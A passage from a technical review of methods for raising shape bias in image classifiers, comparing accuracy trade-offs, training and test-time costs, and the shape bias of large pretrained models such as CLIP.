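| ResNet-34: ordinary to event-camera teacher | 4.2 | 16 | 0.26 |
| DeiT-S: class token to shape token | 7.6 | 8 | 0.95 |
| DeiT-S: shape token to SIN only | 15.2 | 46 | 0.33 |

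Of these changes, joint training loses the least accuracy per point of shape bias gained, and switching to the shape token loses the most. In DeiT-S, the switch lowers accuracy by nearly one point for each point of shape bias gained, almost three times the rate of loss when moving from the shape token to a network trained on SIN alone.

That rate is poor even compared with choosing at random between two networks, the distilled DeiT-S and the SIN-only DeiT-S. If a random 15% of images go to the SIN-only network and the rest to the distilled network's class token, expected accuracy is 0.85 × 75.3 + 0.15 × 52.5 = 71.9%. The shape bias is about 0.85 × 39 + 0.15 × 93 = 47%, provided that both networks match one of the two cues equally often. This equals the shape token's bias, with accuracy 4.2 points higher. A useful shape token should do better than this mixture, which is impractical because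 it needs two networks and ignores the image when choosing between them.

The shape token probably does badly here because of its inaccurate teacher, whose mistakes lower the token's accuracy without raising its shape bias.

The calculation is limited because the three DeiT-S results come from two separately trained networks, not one network with an adjustable setting. The SIN-only network also trained without data augmentation, and a fairer recipe would probably make it more accurate, which would make the shape token look even worse by comparison. Naseer and colleagues give no numerical shape bias for an ordinary DeiT-S, so the 4.5 points of accuracy lost between ordinary training and the distilled class token can't be compared with a gain in shape bias. Because shape bias is a ratio, a one-point gain near 40% may not represent the same improvement in shape recognition as one near 90%.

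Adversarial training also increases shape bias but substantially lowers clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 70.4% and a clean accuracy of 57.9%, a loss of 0.38 points of accuracy for each point of shape bias gained.

In Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, ordinary data augmentation raised shape bias with the least loss of accuracy. DeepAugment gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 39% and a clean accuracy of 76.7%, half a point above the original network. Adding AugMix raised the shape bias to 52%, with an accuracy of 75.8%. The combination has a higher shape bias than the joint SIN network and is 1.2 points more accurate. It is a clear exception to the general trade-off between shape bias and accuracy, and none of the label, loss or architectural methods with a full ImageNet result comes close to it.

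### Training and running costs

Creating SIN takes one pass of style transfer over 1.3 million photographs, after which any number of networks can train on the stored copy. The joint network trains for 45 epochs on a doubled dataset, so it processes as many images as in 90 ordinary epochs. Fine-tuning brings the total to 150, not counting the original ImageNet training. None of this adds computation at test time.

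Shape-texture training also doubles the number of images per epoch and runs style transfer continuously. The finished network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary ResNet-50. Li and colleagues compared it with an ensemble that combines the predictions of two networks, one trained on shape labels and the other on texture labels. The ensemble was slightly more accurate on clean photographs, at 77.2%, but needs twice the computation at test time. It was slightly less accurate on corrupted and stylized images, and seven points less accurate under the FGSM attack.

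Informative Dropout compares every patch with 49 patches, including itself. In ResNet-50's first layer, this takes about three quarters as much arithmetic as the layer's 64 filters, because each comparison covers the same input values as one filter. This is a small part of the whole network's computation and is needed only during training. Permuted AdaIN adds even less computation, since it only swaps some means and standard deviations. SagNets train a second copy of the later layers and then discard it.

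Distillation requires more computation and data than is apparent from the loss formula. The event-camera method runs the student on two versions of each photograph and the teacher on the matching recording. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, each training step takes about 2.3 times the usual amount. The method also needs a trained teacher and event-camera recordings of the dataset.

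Of these methods, only Top-K and the prototype network add computation at test time. Top-K ranks the activations in each channel for every image, and the prototype network compares its features with all 50 prototypes. Both steps require little computation compared with the convolutions.

### Large pretrained models

Some large models have a high shape bias without any of these methods. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* measured several in 2024, including versions of CLIP:

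| Model | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22.3 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 19.7–21.0 |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 25.5 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 45.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 59.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32.1 |

The largest CLIP transformer has a higher shape bias than any method in the ImageNet table except training on SIN alone. This fits Burgert and colleagues' 2025 finding that a CLIP transformer came closest to people.

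More data alone does not explain this. The CLIP ResNet-50 learned from captions too, but its shape bias is no higher than that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Gavrikov and Keuper also measured a shape bias of 21% in a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images, the same as in their baseline. Size and architecture seem to matter as well, but the models in the table differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

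These methods therefore offer little to someone who can use a large transformer as it is. They may still help people who need a small CNN or have to train on specialized images that no large model covers well, though even then heavy augmentation is the first thing to try.

Fine-tuning large models could be a more interesting use of these methods. Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs cut CLIP's shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1% and the joint SIN network's from 37% to 23%. Part of CLIP's drop may come from a change in how it answers, since the original compares the image with written class names and the fine-tuned version uses a trained classifier. But if fine-tuning on photographs generally makes networks rely more on texture, a method that limits this effect while keeping clean accuracy would be useful. Shape-texture labels and permuted AdaIN are the obvious candidates because both can run alongside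 ordinary training. Their experiments used ResNets and similar CNNs, so their effect on a pretrained transformer is unknown.
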